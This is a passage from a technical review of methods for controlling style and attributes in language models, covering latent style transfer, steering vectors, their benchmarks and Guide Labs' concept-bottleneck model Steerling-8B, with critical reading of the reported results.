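Horvitz and colleagues tested the method on short emails from Enron. Annotators judged whether each rewrite had the requested formality, kept the original meaning and was fluent. The last column shows an automatic fluency score for comparison. Mix and Match is an earlier method that searches for a better text by replacing one token at a time.

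| | Formality | Meaning | Fluency | Joint | Automatic fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Mix and Match | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| ParaGuide | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

ParaGuide was the best of the three, but its joint score of 0.33 is low. It was much better at making emails informal (0.90) than formal (0.39). STRAP had the highest automatic fluency score, but annotators found almost none of its text fluent. Horvitz and colleagues found that their version of STRAP produced highly repetitive text, and they suspect it had too little fine-tuning data.

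Matching the requested sentiment again conflicted with preserving the content. As guidance strength increased from its lowest to highest setting, the share of emails with the requested sentiment rose from 56 to 80 percent, while the similarity score fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

### Scoring the whole text against an author's manner

Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, also use style embeddings, but their method, StyleMC, edits a finished draft. It gives each version x of a source text x₀ an energy, which is lower for better versions:

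E(x) = α₁ · unlikely wording + α₂ · distance from the author's style + α₃ · change in meaning + α₄ · number of changed tokens

The weights α balance these goals. To judge wording, the method uses a language model adapted to the author. The adaptation works as in Yang and Klein's FUDGE, except that the small network predicts the style embedding of the finished text instead of a single attribute. An unadapted model would penalise the author's unusual choices as unlikely.

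The program then masks two tokens at a time, has another model fill the gap, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its energy. It never changes nouns, which Khan and colleagues expected to carry content more often than style. It makes 80 times as many attempts as the text has tokens, or 2,400 for a 30-token text, so the search is slow.

StyleMC and GPT-4 rewrote Reddit comments in the style of other users, given 16 comments by each target user. In one comment, an investor joked about "some hope for my -70% gains". StyleMC changed only the opening words. GPT-4, prompted to imitate the same target author, wrote of "a glimmer of hope to my 70% losses", which keeps the fact but loses the joke of calling losses negative gains.

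The style scores are harder to interpret, because both StyleMC and ParaGuide did better when the style model used for scoring resembled the one used for steering. The table compares both methods with prompted models. ParaGuide's figures come from its strongest setting and show how often the rewrite was closer in style to the target author than to the source author. StyleMC's figures measure how similar its rewrites are to the target style.

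| | Same or related style model | Different style model |
|---|---|---|
| ParaGuide | 74% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 54% | 48% |
| StyleMC | 0.768 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4 | 0.738 | 0.723 |

In both comparisons, the prompted model scores higher when a different style model is used for scoring. The steered text may therefore match features that one style model measures without matching the author's overall style. Human judges might settle the question, but Khan and colleagues used only automatic scores because people struggle to tell individual authors' styles apart.

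The style embedding captures some features that a person can name. When Khan and colleagues moved it from a user's normal style toward the style of the same user's comments without capital letters, the generated text contained fewer capitals. Moving it toward comments without punctuation similarly reduced punctuation.

### Building a style from small edits

If a style consists of many small habits, a system might change it through a series of simple edits. *StylePTB* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark to test this idea. It contains 21 elementary edits, such as putting a sentence in the future tense, making it passive, removing an adjective or emphasising the verb, and 32 combinations of edits. Automatic rules produced most of the edited sentences, and people wrote the rest.

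Lyu and colleagues tested whether these elementary edits can produce familiar styles by trying to reproduce 50 formality rewrites and 50 sentiment rewrites by hand. The edits, together with corrections to spelling and capitalization, were enough for 72 percent of the formality rewrites and 82 percent of the sentiment rewrites. Nearly half of the formality rewrites needed more than one edit.

Models handled easy edits well. A fine-tuned GPT-2 shared 0.895 of its words with the correct answer when changing a sentence to the future tense, compared with 0.954 for people. Emphasising an adjective requires rebuilding the sentence, and GPT-2 scored 0.263 on that task, compared with 0.834 for people.

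They then tested two combinations of edits in three ways. First, they applied two GPT-2 models in turn, each trained for one edit. Second, they trained a single model on separate edits and requested both at once. Third, they trained a single model on both the separate edits and examples of the combinations. The table reports the same measure of word overlap.

| | Future tense and passive | Past tense and phrase removed |
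|---|---|---|
| Two models in turn | 0.391 | 0.714 |
| One model, trained on single edits | 0.419 | 0.542 |
| One model, also trained on combinations | 0.496 | 0.772 |

The model trained only on single edits usually made just one of the two changes, such as changing the tense but not the voice. Lyu and colleagues believe that applying two models in turn accumulates the errors of both. Similarly, when LatentOps made edits in sequence, later edits partly undid earlier ones. Training on combinations of edits helped, but it requires examples of those combinations, which a method for composing separate controls is supposed to avoid.

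The benchmark is also narrow. *Fine-grained Text Style Transfer with Diffusion-Based Language Models* (2023) notes that all the benchmark's examples derive from only 7,719 different sentences, none longer than 12 words.

A system can also score well on word overlap by leaving a sentence unchanged. Subramani and colleagues report that their vectors, at a strength of 0.25, beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of the StylePTB edits for which both had scores. But in their ten sample edits of sentiment, seven sentences were still unchanged at a strength of 0.5. Moving a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back keeps nearly all the same words, so an unchanged copy would score well on that edit, and some of their good results may come from copying.

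### Which automatic scores agree with people?

Prompting a language model to judge a rewrite can be more flexible than measuring word overlap, but how well its ratings match human ratings depends on the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4's style ratings for sentiment agreed well with human ratings in Hindi (a correlation of 0.87) and Bengali (0.82). For Llama 3.1, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were −0.11 and −0.17.

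Removing toxic language from English text was harder to judge. GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 for style and 0.46 for content, compared with 0.36 for a trained classifier on style and 0.14 for BLEU on content. Even with GPT-4 as the judge, a small difference in content scores is weak evidence that one method preserves more content than another.

Pauli and colleagues propose a content measure that allows for the requested change. A language model computes the probability of each token in the rewrite under three instructions: to change the style, to paraphrase the source and to repeat it. The content score for n tokens is

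C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

In our review, "tender" is likely under the instruction to make the text positive, so it lowers the score only a little. "Sushi" is unlikely under all three instructions, so it lowers the score more. However, the score could be too high if the model also assigns a high probability to invented praise under the instruction to make the text positive.

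### Prompted models and the remaining uses of latent methods

For common styles such as formality, a user can now just ask a large language model for a rewrite. Pauli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models make it easy to rewrite text in any style, even without training data. The comparisons above used GPT-3.5 and a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which are several generations old. Latent methods had mixed results even against these older models, and the comparisons can't show that a latent method would beat a current one.

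Latent methods are more promising when used to edit a large model's output. When StyleMC started from GPT-4's rewrites instead of the source comments, similarity to the target author rose from 0.738 to 0.791 on the related style model and from 0.723 to 0.802 on the different one. Content similarity fell only from 0.741 to 0.728. This is better evidence than StyleMC's results alone, because similarity rose on both style models.

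Methods like StyleMC may also suit users who want few changes or need to keep their text private. StyleMC's models are small enough to run on one or two graphics cards, so a user doesn't have to send the text to an outside company. Khan and colleagues also used StyleMC to disguise who had written a text. They measured the error rate of an author-matching program at the setting where it misses true matches as often as it reports false ones. StyleMC raised this rate from 11.6 to 36.3 percent, while GPT-4 raised it to 32.4 percent with far more edits. However, the matching program relied on a style model related to the one that steered StyleMC, so a different program might still identify the author.

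## Do these methods control the hidden states of large language models?

Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 call desserts tasty instead of bland by shifting its hidden states. Researchers have since applied similar shifts to chat models with billions of parameters. These models can follow instructions such as "answer warmly", so the shifts should be judged against a simple prompt.

### From labelled examples to a steering vector

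A steering vector v for positive sentiment is the model's average hidden state h at one layer as it reads reviews labelled positive, minus the average as it reads reviews labelled negative. Subramani and colleagues do the same subtraction with their sentence vectors.

While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at the same layer, and the layers above continue as usual:

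h ← h + α · v

A negative strength α pushes the text toward complaint. Another way to get a direction from the labels is to train a probe, a logistic regression whose weights w separate the positive hidden states from the negative ones. The program then adds w instead of the difference in means.

*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) describes both as special cases of classifier guidance, with the score f(h) = w · h + b. The gradient of this score is w for every h, so a furious review and a delighted one get the same push, and so do the tokens "chicken" and "dry". The push can still affect the finished texts differently, because the higher layers combine it with the rest of the hidden state.

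In practice, the program may also rescale each shifted hidden state to its original length, which von Rütte and colleagues found important. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the program adds 2 to the first number. The result, (5, 4), has length 6.4, and rescaling turns it into (3.9, 3.1). The second number has fallen from 4 to 3.1, even though the steering vector changes only the first. Rescaling after adding a large steering vector therefore weakens whatever else the hidden state encodes.

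### Why a good detector can be a poor guide

It seems natural to steer with the direction that detects the attribute most accurately. An invented example shows why this can go wrong. Let s be the sentiment of a review, either 1 or −1, and let n be how much the review talks about the food, which follows the standard bell curve and has nothing to do with the sentiment. The hidden state consists of two numbers:

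h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n

The difference in means is (2, 0), because n averages out. As a detector, it uses only h₁ and classifies 84 percent of reviews correctly. The direction (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ = s and classifies every review correctly, because subtracting h₂ removes the food's contribution to h₁. But (1, −1) is worse for steering than the difference in means, because it also lowers h₂, which has no connection with sentiment.

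Von Rütte and colleagues compared detection with steering in Llama-2 and Mistral, using a 7-billion-parameter chat model and an unadapted base model from each family. For each concept, they used 512 labelled examples, mostly chatbot replies that people had rated for humour, creativity or quality. Besides the two directions above, they tried one that can be found without labels. They took the differences between random pairs of examples and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which those differences varied most.

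The steering score is the change in how often the concept appeared divided by the relative increase in perplexity. The table shows the average score over the four models, and higher is better.

| Concept | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Quality | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
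| Appropriateness | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Logistic regression detected concepts most accurately, but the difference in means steered as well or better for every concept except appropriateness. More accurate detection clearly went with better steering only for truthfulness, the concept that most earlier research had used, so the link that research suggested doesn't hold for other concepts.

Humour was harder to steer than truthfulness, but it was possible. In the best setting, on the Llama-2 chat model, 84 percent of replies were humorous when steered toward humour and 26 percent when steered away from it. Such settings were hard to find because no combination of direction, layers and strength worked for every concept and model.

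Steering for appropriateness also failed. A reply counted as appropriate if it complied with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. The label had a clear meaning, and logistic regression could detect it with about 90 percent accuracy in the later layers of the Llama-2 chat model. But steering along the appropriateness direction made the model comply more, or refuse more, whatever the request was. The training examples don't obviously explain this, because they paired both kinds of request with both compliant replies and refusals.

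### A push that depends on the text

A fixed vector also can't express some goals. Suppose one number in the hidden state measures how favourable a review is, and we want a mildly favourable review with a value of 1. The value needs to go up for a furious review at −2 and down for a gushing one at 3, but a fixed steering vector moves both in the same direction. A nonlinear classifier trained to recognise mild praise could have a score that peaks at 1, and its gradient would then point toward 1 from either side.

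Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use such a classifier for several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, works as follows:

1. The language model answers questions in different tones, and the program records the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
2. A small network with two hidden layers of 256 units learns to predict the tone from this hidden state.
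3. While the language model generates text, the program runs its hidden states through the classifier and computes L = (average logit of the tones to avoid) − (average logit of the tones to add).
4. The program moves the hidden states a step against the gradient, h ← h − α∇L, and may repeat this with smaller steps.

The Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues also followed a classifier's gradient, but it had to backpropagate through GPT-2, whereas K-Steering backpropagates only through the small classifier. K-Steering still takes far more computation than adding a fixed vector.

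No existing dataset had many attributes that could sensibly occur together in one answer, so Oozeer and colleagues had a language model write two new ones. ToneBank contains 1,184 questions to answer in tones such as expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise. DebateMix contains 978 debate questions and ten rhetorical styles, including analogy, moral framing and conceding a minor point before moving to a stronger one.

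The experiments compared K-Steering with contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference-in-means vectors of the requested attributes, and with deep causal transcoding, which finds 256 candidate vectors without labels. For each method, a program searched for the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A separate classifier at the model's last layer then estimated the probability of each requested attribute. The table shows how much steering raised this probability in percentage points, averaged over three models on ToneBank and two on DebateMix.

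| Attributes requested | Contrastive activation addition | Deep causal transcoding | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 23 | 42 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

K-Steering has the best average in each row. For two tones on Mistral, however, it raised the probability by 9 points while contrastive activation addition raised it by 12, which contradicts Oozeer and colleagues' statement that K-Steering beat or tied with the other methods in every case. The decline from one attribute to three occurs partly because the classifier's probabilities for all the tones add up to 100 percent, so three requested tones can't average more than 33 percent.

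The measure may also favour K-Steering, because the scoring classifier has the same design as the steering classifier. To check the measure, the researchers took the cases where the classifier's scores for K-Steering and contrastive activation addition differed most, and asked GPT-4o-mini which texts showed the attributes more strongly. It agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. This is weak support for the measure, because random guesses would agree at least that often about 15 percent of the time.

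When the researchers steered all layers at once instead of one, the advantage disappeared. On six pairs of debate styles, both methods usually scored close to 0.8 out of 1, and neither was clearly better. Repeating small gradient steps helped up to a point, while repeating large ones made the text incoherent. A nonlinear classifier can steer more flexibly, but there is little evidence that it produces better text.

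### Asking a language model about the hidden states

K-Steering needs labelled examples of every tone. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) replaces the small classifier with a language model that answers questions about hidden states, so a user can describe the attribute in words.

This decoder starts as a copy of the model the researchers want to examine. To train it, they give the original model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary question such as "What colour is the sky?" They take the hidden states from a middle layer and insert them into the decoder's input, along with the question "How will the assistant speak?" The decoder learns to answer "Like a pirate".

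In some examples, the researchers leave out the hidden states of the instruction and keep only those of the question after it, because the decoder could otherwise copy a word such as "pirate" from the instruction. The decoder can still succeed because attention has already carried information about the instruction into the later tokens. The full training set has 16,732 examples, which cover personas, goals and facts given in the prompt.

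For control, the user writes a question and the answer it should have, such as "Is the reviewer pleased?" and "Yes". The program computes

L = −log p(answer | hidden states, question)

and the gradient of L shows how to change the hidden states so that the decoder becomes more likely to give that answer. In practice, Pan and colleagues carry the gradient further back and change the original model's weights. Their control experiments are therefore a form of fine-tuning guided by hidden states, and the change stays in the model afterwards.

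One test of control used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they contain a stereotype. An unbiased model would assign similar log-likelihoods to the two sentences in a pair, and the stereotyped sentence would be the more likely one in half of the pairs.

| | Prefers the stereotype | Average difference in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 64.3% | 4.05 |
| Prompt asking for no bias | 67.9% | 3.95 |
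| Fine-tuning toward a steering vector | 61.5% | 4.38 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred sentences | 61.7% | 3.82 |
| LatentQA | 60.9% | 3.70 |

LatentQA scored best, though its lead over fine-tuning on preferred sentences is about the size of the stated uncertainty. Fine-tuning toward a steering vector made the model prefer stereotypes less often, but it widened the gap in likelihood between paired sentences because it overshot in some pairs and made the less stereotyped sentence more likely. Pan and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't represent bias as a linear direction.

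In a less formal test, the decoder was used to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward a persona that loves the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended the bridge's toll plaza. A steering vector for the same persona produced bridge puns that turned into gibberish. The decoder had never trained on this persona, which suggests that it can turn a new description into a usable direction.

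A person can read the question and the answer, so the intended control is clear. It is harder to know whether the decoder's answer describes the hidden states correctly, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that its answers may be fabricated. In a test of identifying a hidden persona from a list of 25 scientists, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 92 percent of the time and the 1-billion-parameter version 12 percent.

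### Adding several vectors

With fixed vectors, the obvious way to request a text that is both positive and formal is to add both. As with two classifiers' directions, they can interfere if they aren't at right angles. If v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and the program adds them with strengths α₁ and α₂, the hidden state moves along v₁ by

α₁ + α₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Suppose both strengths are 6. If the vectors are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the movement along v₁ is 6, as intended. A cosine of 0.5 increases it to 9, which may damage the text, and a cosine of −0.5 reduces it to 3.

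Averaging the vectors, as in the comparison with K-Steering, also weakens them. If three vectors are at right angles, each contributes only a third of its original strength. An earlier study by van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that adding the vectors for several behaviours was largely unsuccessful.

MAT-Steer, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the vectors to avoid such conflicts. As Oozeer and colleagues describe it, a term in the training keeps the vectors at right angles, and a gate for each attribute sets how strongly its vector acts on each token. In outline, the update is

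h ← h + Σ gᵢ(h) · vᵢ

where gᵢ is the gate for attribute i. The directions stay fixed, but the strengths depend on the text. For our restaurant review, a gate could in principle push hard on the word that judges the chicken and leave "chicken" alone. The price is extra training for every attribute.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, returned to plain addition but added each vector at its own layer. They steered both the language and the conciseness of answers in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They derived the language vectors from 260 sentences in each of ten languages, and the conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise".

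Steering for language worked best at an early layer, and steering for conciseness worked best nearer the middle. In the smallest model, the program therefore added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. A transformer layer adds its results to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so much of the language vector is still present at layer 14.

The combination could set both attributes without further training. When the steered 8-billion-parameter model was asked in English how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, it replied in German with one short sentence. But it said only that vaccines protect against infection, illness and pain, and left out herd immunity.

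Kang and colleagues scored the answers to 70 prompts for language, shortening and relevance, then took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any of them is low. On average, each of the four models scored lower with the two vectors than with a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. The results also varied considerably between languages.

The researchers link this variation to the angle between the vectors, though they call the evidence preliminary. The language and conciseness vectors were generally close to perpendicular but became slightly more similar at later layers, and composition tended to do worse where the similarity was further from zero. The similarity was larger for languages whose words break into more tokens, so it may reflect text length more than any shared meaning.

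### Steering vectors against prompts

These studies used different attributes and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a common test, *AXBENCH*, with 500 concepts and used it to compare methods on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods included sparse autoencoders, which had become a popular source of steering vectors.

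A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Its training needs no labels. After training, a language model generates a description of each direction, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", from the texts that activate it. A user can then pick a direction by its description and add it to the hidden state like any other steering vector.

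The 500 concepts came from a list of such descriptions. For each concept, another language model wrote examples that contained it, and the Gemma models gave ordinary answers without it. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. In the detection test, some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond only to the word.

In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the program pushed it toward the concept. A language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any 0 makes the overall score 0. The researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its results on the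 other half.

The table averages the results over both models and two layers in each. Detection is the chance that a method scores a text with the concept above one without it, and random guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how often a method outscored the sparse autoencoder, with ties counted as half.

| | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) | Beats sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
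| LoReFT (fine-tuning of hidden states) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2-billion model only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
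| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Prompting, the baseline, clearly scored highest in the steering test. A language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the program put it before the user's request. Prompting scored about 1.07 on the larger model, compared with 0.71 on the smaller one, while the steering vectors did little or no better on the larger model.

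The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high on steering. This agrees with what von Rütte's team had found on far fewer concepts. Similarly, using labelled examples to choose the direction from a sparse autoencoder raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better than the other steering vectors because its training includes the steering. It learns a single direction w, which has to both detect the concept and produce it. A token's detection score is the dot product of its hidden state and w, with negative values set to zero. Training adds w to the hidden states, scaled by the highest detection scores in the text, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the labelled answers. Training for generation isn't enough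 by itself, since a vector trained only to make the labelled answers likely came last, with a steering score of 0.026.

The results support only limited conclusions about sparse autoencoders, for two reasons. The automatic descriptions tend to name particular words instead of broader ideas, and a wrong description makes a direction look worse than it is. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. The autoencoders' 0.695 looks poor by comparison, but a method can score high on this test without capturing much of the concept's meaning.

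Increasing the strength of the steering vector always made the answers follow the instruction less well. In our restaurant example, a strong enough vector for praise might produce a glowing text that no longer reviews the meal. With a prompt, we can't adjust the strength in this way, but we can ask for the praise and the review together.

### Predicting when steering will work

Wu and colleagues had to choose a new strength for every concept. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, studied how much the right strength varies and whether it can be predicted early from the model's hidden states. They generated 1.42 million texts by steering three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using 45 strengths for the difference in means and 18 for a linear probe.

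GPT-5-nano labeled each text as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if the text no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 texts. The researchers left out combinations where the model showed the concept without steering.

As the strength rose, the results went from understeering to oversteering, with some successes in between. The table shows the share of successes for the difference in means. The concepts range from surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, through discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question, to personas and topics.

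| | All concepts | Surface | Discourse | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

These shares are low partly because they include strengths that were certain to be too weak or too strong. A developer who searches for the right strength will do better. But the range of successful strengths differed greatly between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, almost no strengths lay between understeering and oversteering. The probe needed about 20 times as large a strength on Qwen and Gemma as on Llama, so a developer can't interpret a value of α without testing it on the model in question.

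Emojis and capital letters were the hardest attributes to steer, which is also surprising because they are the easiest for a person to define and check. Fan and colleagues suggest that straight directions capture such surface features less well than more abstract features.

To predict the outcome, their program generates only the first six tokens with the steered model. It then runs the same tokens through the model without the steering vector and compares the hidden states. At the steered layer, the difference is exactly α · v. Later layers may pass this difference on, change its direction or cancel it. A set of decision trees trained on these differences predicts whether the finished text will be understeered, successful or oversteered.

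Macro-F1 measures the accuracy of the predictions, giving the three outcomes equal weight and reaching 1 when every prediction is correct. For the difference in means, it was about 0.80 on concepts the trees had trained on and 0.72 on 30 new ones. For the probe, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on the new concepts. The trees correctly classified at least 87 percent of oversteered texts but misclassified successes as understeering in 20 to 37 percent of cases. The direction of the change in the hidden states mattered more than its size, and the first two tokens provided over three quarters of the useful information.

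This reduces the computation needed to find a strength that works. The program estimates the chance of success at every strength, generates full texts for the most promising ones and stops when the judge accepts a text. With up to 20 attempts per prompt, it reached about 98 percent of the success rate of trying all 45 strengths, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. However, the search has to start again for each new prompt, and it still relies on another language model to decide whether the text has the attribute.

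## What changes when concept labels are built into training?

Developers extract a steering vector from a finished model, so they must test it to find out whether it has the labeled effect. They can also use the labels during training, which assigns each attribute to a part of the model from the start.

### Control codes and concept bottlenecks

CTRL, the model with more than 50 control codes, is a simple example from 2019. Its developers put a code for the kind of text at the start of each training text. Users can tell what a code means, but its effect is hard to trace because it spreads through every layer together with the rest of the prompt. If the model writes "tender" after a code for positive reviews, nothing in the model shows how much the code influenced that choice.

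A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction from the labelled attributes, which this literature calls concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. The first part of the network turns an input x into scores c for concepts that people have named, and the second part predicts the output y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

To predict the star rating of our restaurant review, the first part might score "praises the food" and "complains about the service", and the second part would add up the scores using learned weights. A person can read the scores, or change one and see how the rating changes.

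A model needs more information to write a review than to rate one. For example, the score for "praises the food" can't determine whether the next word should be "chicken" or "lamb". In 2024, Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues therefore added unknown concepts, which have no labels and carry the information that the labeled concepts leave out. Early concept bottlenecks for language used short lists of concepts. Sun and colleagues (2025), for example, had ChatGPT define concepts for a few datasets of reviews and news.

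Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger version, Steerling-8B. This is a diffusion language model from 2026 with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. It writes text from left to right in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the masked tokens within each block. All the measurements of Steerling-8B below are the company's own and still need independent confirmation.

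### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

No existing set of concept labels was broad enough for this, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. It works in three stages:

1. A program cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, gives each passage 10 to 15 tags for properties such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produces 14 million different tags.
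2. The program groups the tags into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning and drops about 17,000 that Mistral-Small rates as incoherent. Mistral-Small names and describes the rest, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. A much smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the passages to predict their concepts. It then labels the full collection of 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 come from the clusters and mostly describe content, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Guide Labs created the others separately, including about 80 for tone. Some cluster labels also describe style, such as "Second-Person Address", but the list covers content in far more detail than style.

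Each label applies to a whole passage. If our review has the label "complains about the service", the training data doesn't mark "forgot our drinks" as the complaint. The labels are also incomplete, so a missing label may only mean that the smaller model overlooked the concept.

Mistral-Small also rated how clearly each label applied to its passage, on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central. The average was 3.50 for concepts from the second stage and 2.94 for those the smaller model predicted. Mistral-Small had written the original tags, so it isn't an independent judge. People also rated samples of 50 passages from the first two stages, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher. They didn't rate the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from.

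### Do the names make sense to people?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster. To test for this, Guide Labs listed the words that are unusually common in each concept's passages, using

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where w is a word and c a concept. A word that occurs once in 1,000 words in the concept's passages and once in 100,000 words overall has a lift of 100.

Nine annotators first looked at the word lists for 100 concepts with the concept names hidden. They suggested a name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They rated the list recognisable in 55 percent of responses, borderline in 27 percent and incoherent in 17 percent. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

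| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than the ones people wrote, but Mistral-Small had an advantage. It was given 50 to 100 of each cluster's tags, while the annotators had only the word list. The names seem to describe the passages well for these 34 concepts. But if 17 percent of the word lists in the whole set are incoherent, several thousand concepts have no clear meaning. The study tested only the labels, so it can't show whether Steerling-8B represents each concept in the sense its label gives.

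### Splitting a logit into concepts

In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state h at the top of the stack goes straight to the output layer. This layer has a list of weights W_y for each token y, and the token's logit is the dot product h · W_y. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

The first part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 known concepts. Each has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. The second part, û, comes from 101,196 unknown concepts in the same way. The residual ε is what remains. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones can contribute to a token.

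The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

For the blank after "The chicken was", the contributions to two logits might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | "tender" | "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: praises the food | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2 |
| Known: cooking meat | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 |
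| All unknown concepts | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The logit difference of 3 makes "tender" about 20 times as likely as "dry". If we set the activation of "praises the food" to 0 and change nothing else, the logits become 2.0 for "tender" and 2.2 for "dry", so "dry" is slightly more likely. We can get this result from the table without running the model again.

Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens of a passage. In one example, the model answered a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock. The largest contributions came from "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading", followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". The first was less than three times as large as the fifth, so no single concept explains the answer.

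The three parts add up to exactly h because the program computes the residual ε as h − k̂ − û. They would do so even if someone shuffled all the concept names, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts are good. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design in which the output layer receives only k̂ + û, so all information has to pass through the concepts.

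Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it. The company therefore kept the residual, so some information can bypass the concepts.

### Training the concepts to match their labels

For the split to be informative, "praises the food" has to be active in passages that praise food. The labels don't mark individual tokens, so the training loss uses the probability that concept c occurs at least once in the passage. If k_{c,t} is the activation at token t, this is

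q_c = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_{c,t})

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss compares this with the label y_c, which is 1 if the passage has the label and 0 otherwise:

L_concept = −Σ_c [y_c log q_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − q_c)]

One strongly active token is enough to match a label, so the model can learn where in a passage a concept occurs. But many weak activations can also match the label without locating the concept anywhere. An activation of only 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives a probability of 78 percent. The formula also counts every missing label as 0, even when the concept is present and the labelling model missed it.

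Two further losses apply to the unknown concepts. One trains them to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. The other is an independence penalty, which discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information:

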